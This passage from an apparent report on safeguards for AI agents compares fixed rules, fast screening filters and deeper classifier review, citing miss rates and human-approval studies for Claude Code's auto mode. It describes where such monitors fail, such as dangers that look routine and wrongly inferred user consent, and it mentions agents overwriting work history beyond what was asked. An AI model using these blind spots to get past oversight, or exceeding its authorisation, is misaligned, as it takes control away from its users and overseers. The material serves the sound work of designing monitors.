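These results suggest that fixed rules, lightweight screening and detailed modelling should each handle a different part of the work, but nobody has tested the whole arrangement on agents.

| Method | Where to use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Severe harms that designers can foresee and code can recognise | Harms nobody foresaw, and dangerous cases that don't fit the rule's conditions |
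| Cheap screening | Routine actions | Danger that looks ordinary, or that builds up over several steps |
| Detailed modelling | Actions that are hard to reverse, close to a threshold or changed by new observations | Facts the agent can't find, and mistakes in its own estimates |

Fixed rules should override any estimate, as the policy minimum does in Governed APA. The "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives rules the same priority. According to Anthropic's settings guide, a user's rules for blocking an action or requiring approval apply before an AI classifier judges the action.

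In the process described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and making edits inside the project need no further check, since reading changes nothing and the user can undo the edits. Most other actions go to a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier checks it again, this time reasoning at length.

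| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage examines only the actions that the filter flagged and can clear them, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch dangers that the filter missed. In the message model, where a needless question loses 2 and a preventable leak loses 88, adding this stage is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1.7 percent of actions are dangerous. If a leak does damage of 990, the limit falls to about 0.16 percent. The miss rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 52 real incidents.

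Detailed modelling can catch what a filter misses only if something other than the filter triggers it. One possible trigger is that the action is hard to undo, which ordinary code can often detect from the tool involved. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude judged only 0.8 percent of 998,481 agent actions to be irreversible. Running a check that costs 0.5 on only those actions would add 0.004 to the average cost of an action. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version. A phone agent that mostly sends messages would trigger the check far more often.

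An estimate close to a threshold is another reason to look harder, provided the extra work could move it across.

New observations matter because a model made in advance can't include them. In Hahm and colleagues' phone tasks, revising the diagram helped most where the danger tended to appear partway through. But revising a plan at every step can be counterproductive. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a language model plan at different intervals in a survival game and a route-finding task, and it did best at intermediate frequencies. In the route-finding task, the agent that planned before every move retraced its steps most often. The researchers count this instability as a drawback of planning, along with computation and delay.

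When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. Training taught a smaller model to choose better moments. If a model hasn't had such training, a safety designer would do better to have code trigger a review, for example whenever the agent opens a message from a new sender. These experiments tested game-playing, so the best frequency of reviews for noticing danger could be different.

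Detailed modelling can fail too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite its history. More reasoning about the same text may not fix this, but more information sometimes can. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, mainly because developers gave it more information about its surroundings. It could now check whether code was going to a public or a private destination, which can determine whether an upload is routine or a leak.

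The last resort is to ask the user, and the message model assumes that a user who is asked will always spot the secret. Anthropic tested this kind of assumption by showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6 percent rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. If phone users caught only 13.6 percent of secrets, asking would never be the best option in the message model, and the agent should instead forward the message when *p* is below 0.1 and refuse when it is above. Asking becomes worthwhile only if users catch more than about 22 percent of secrets.

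Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more requests, so asking less often should help, though perhaps not enough. How the agent asks may matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but 3 percent of its requests to take a single action, although plans may give them more to object to. A phone agent could show the login code and the recipient's name side by side instead of making a general request for approval. For the most serious actions, a person may still need to do the checking. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks every action by hand.
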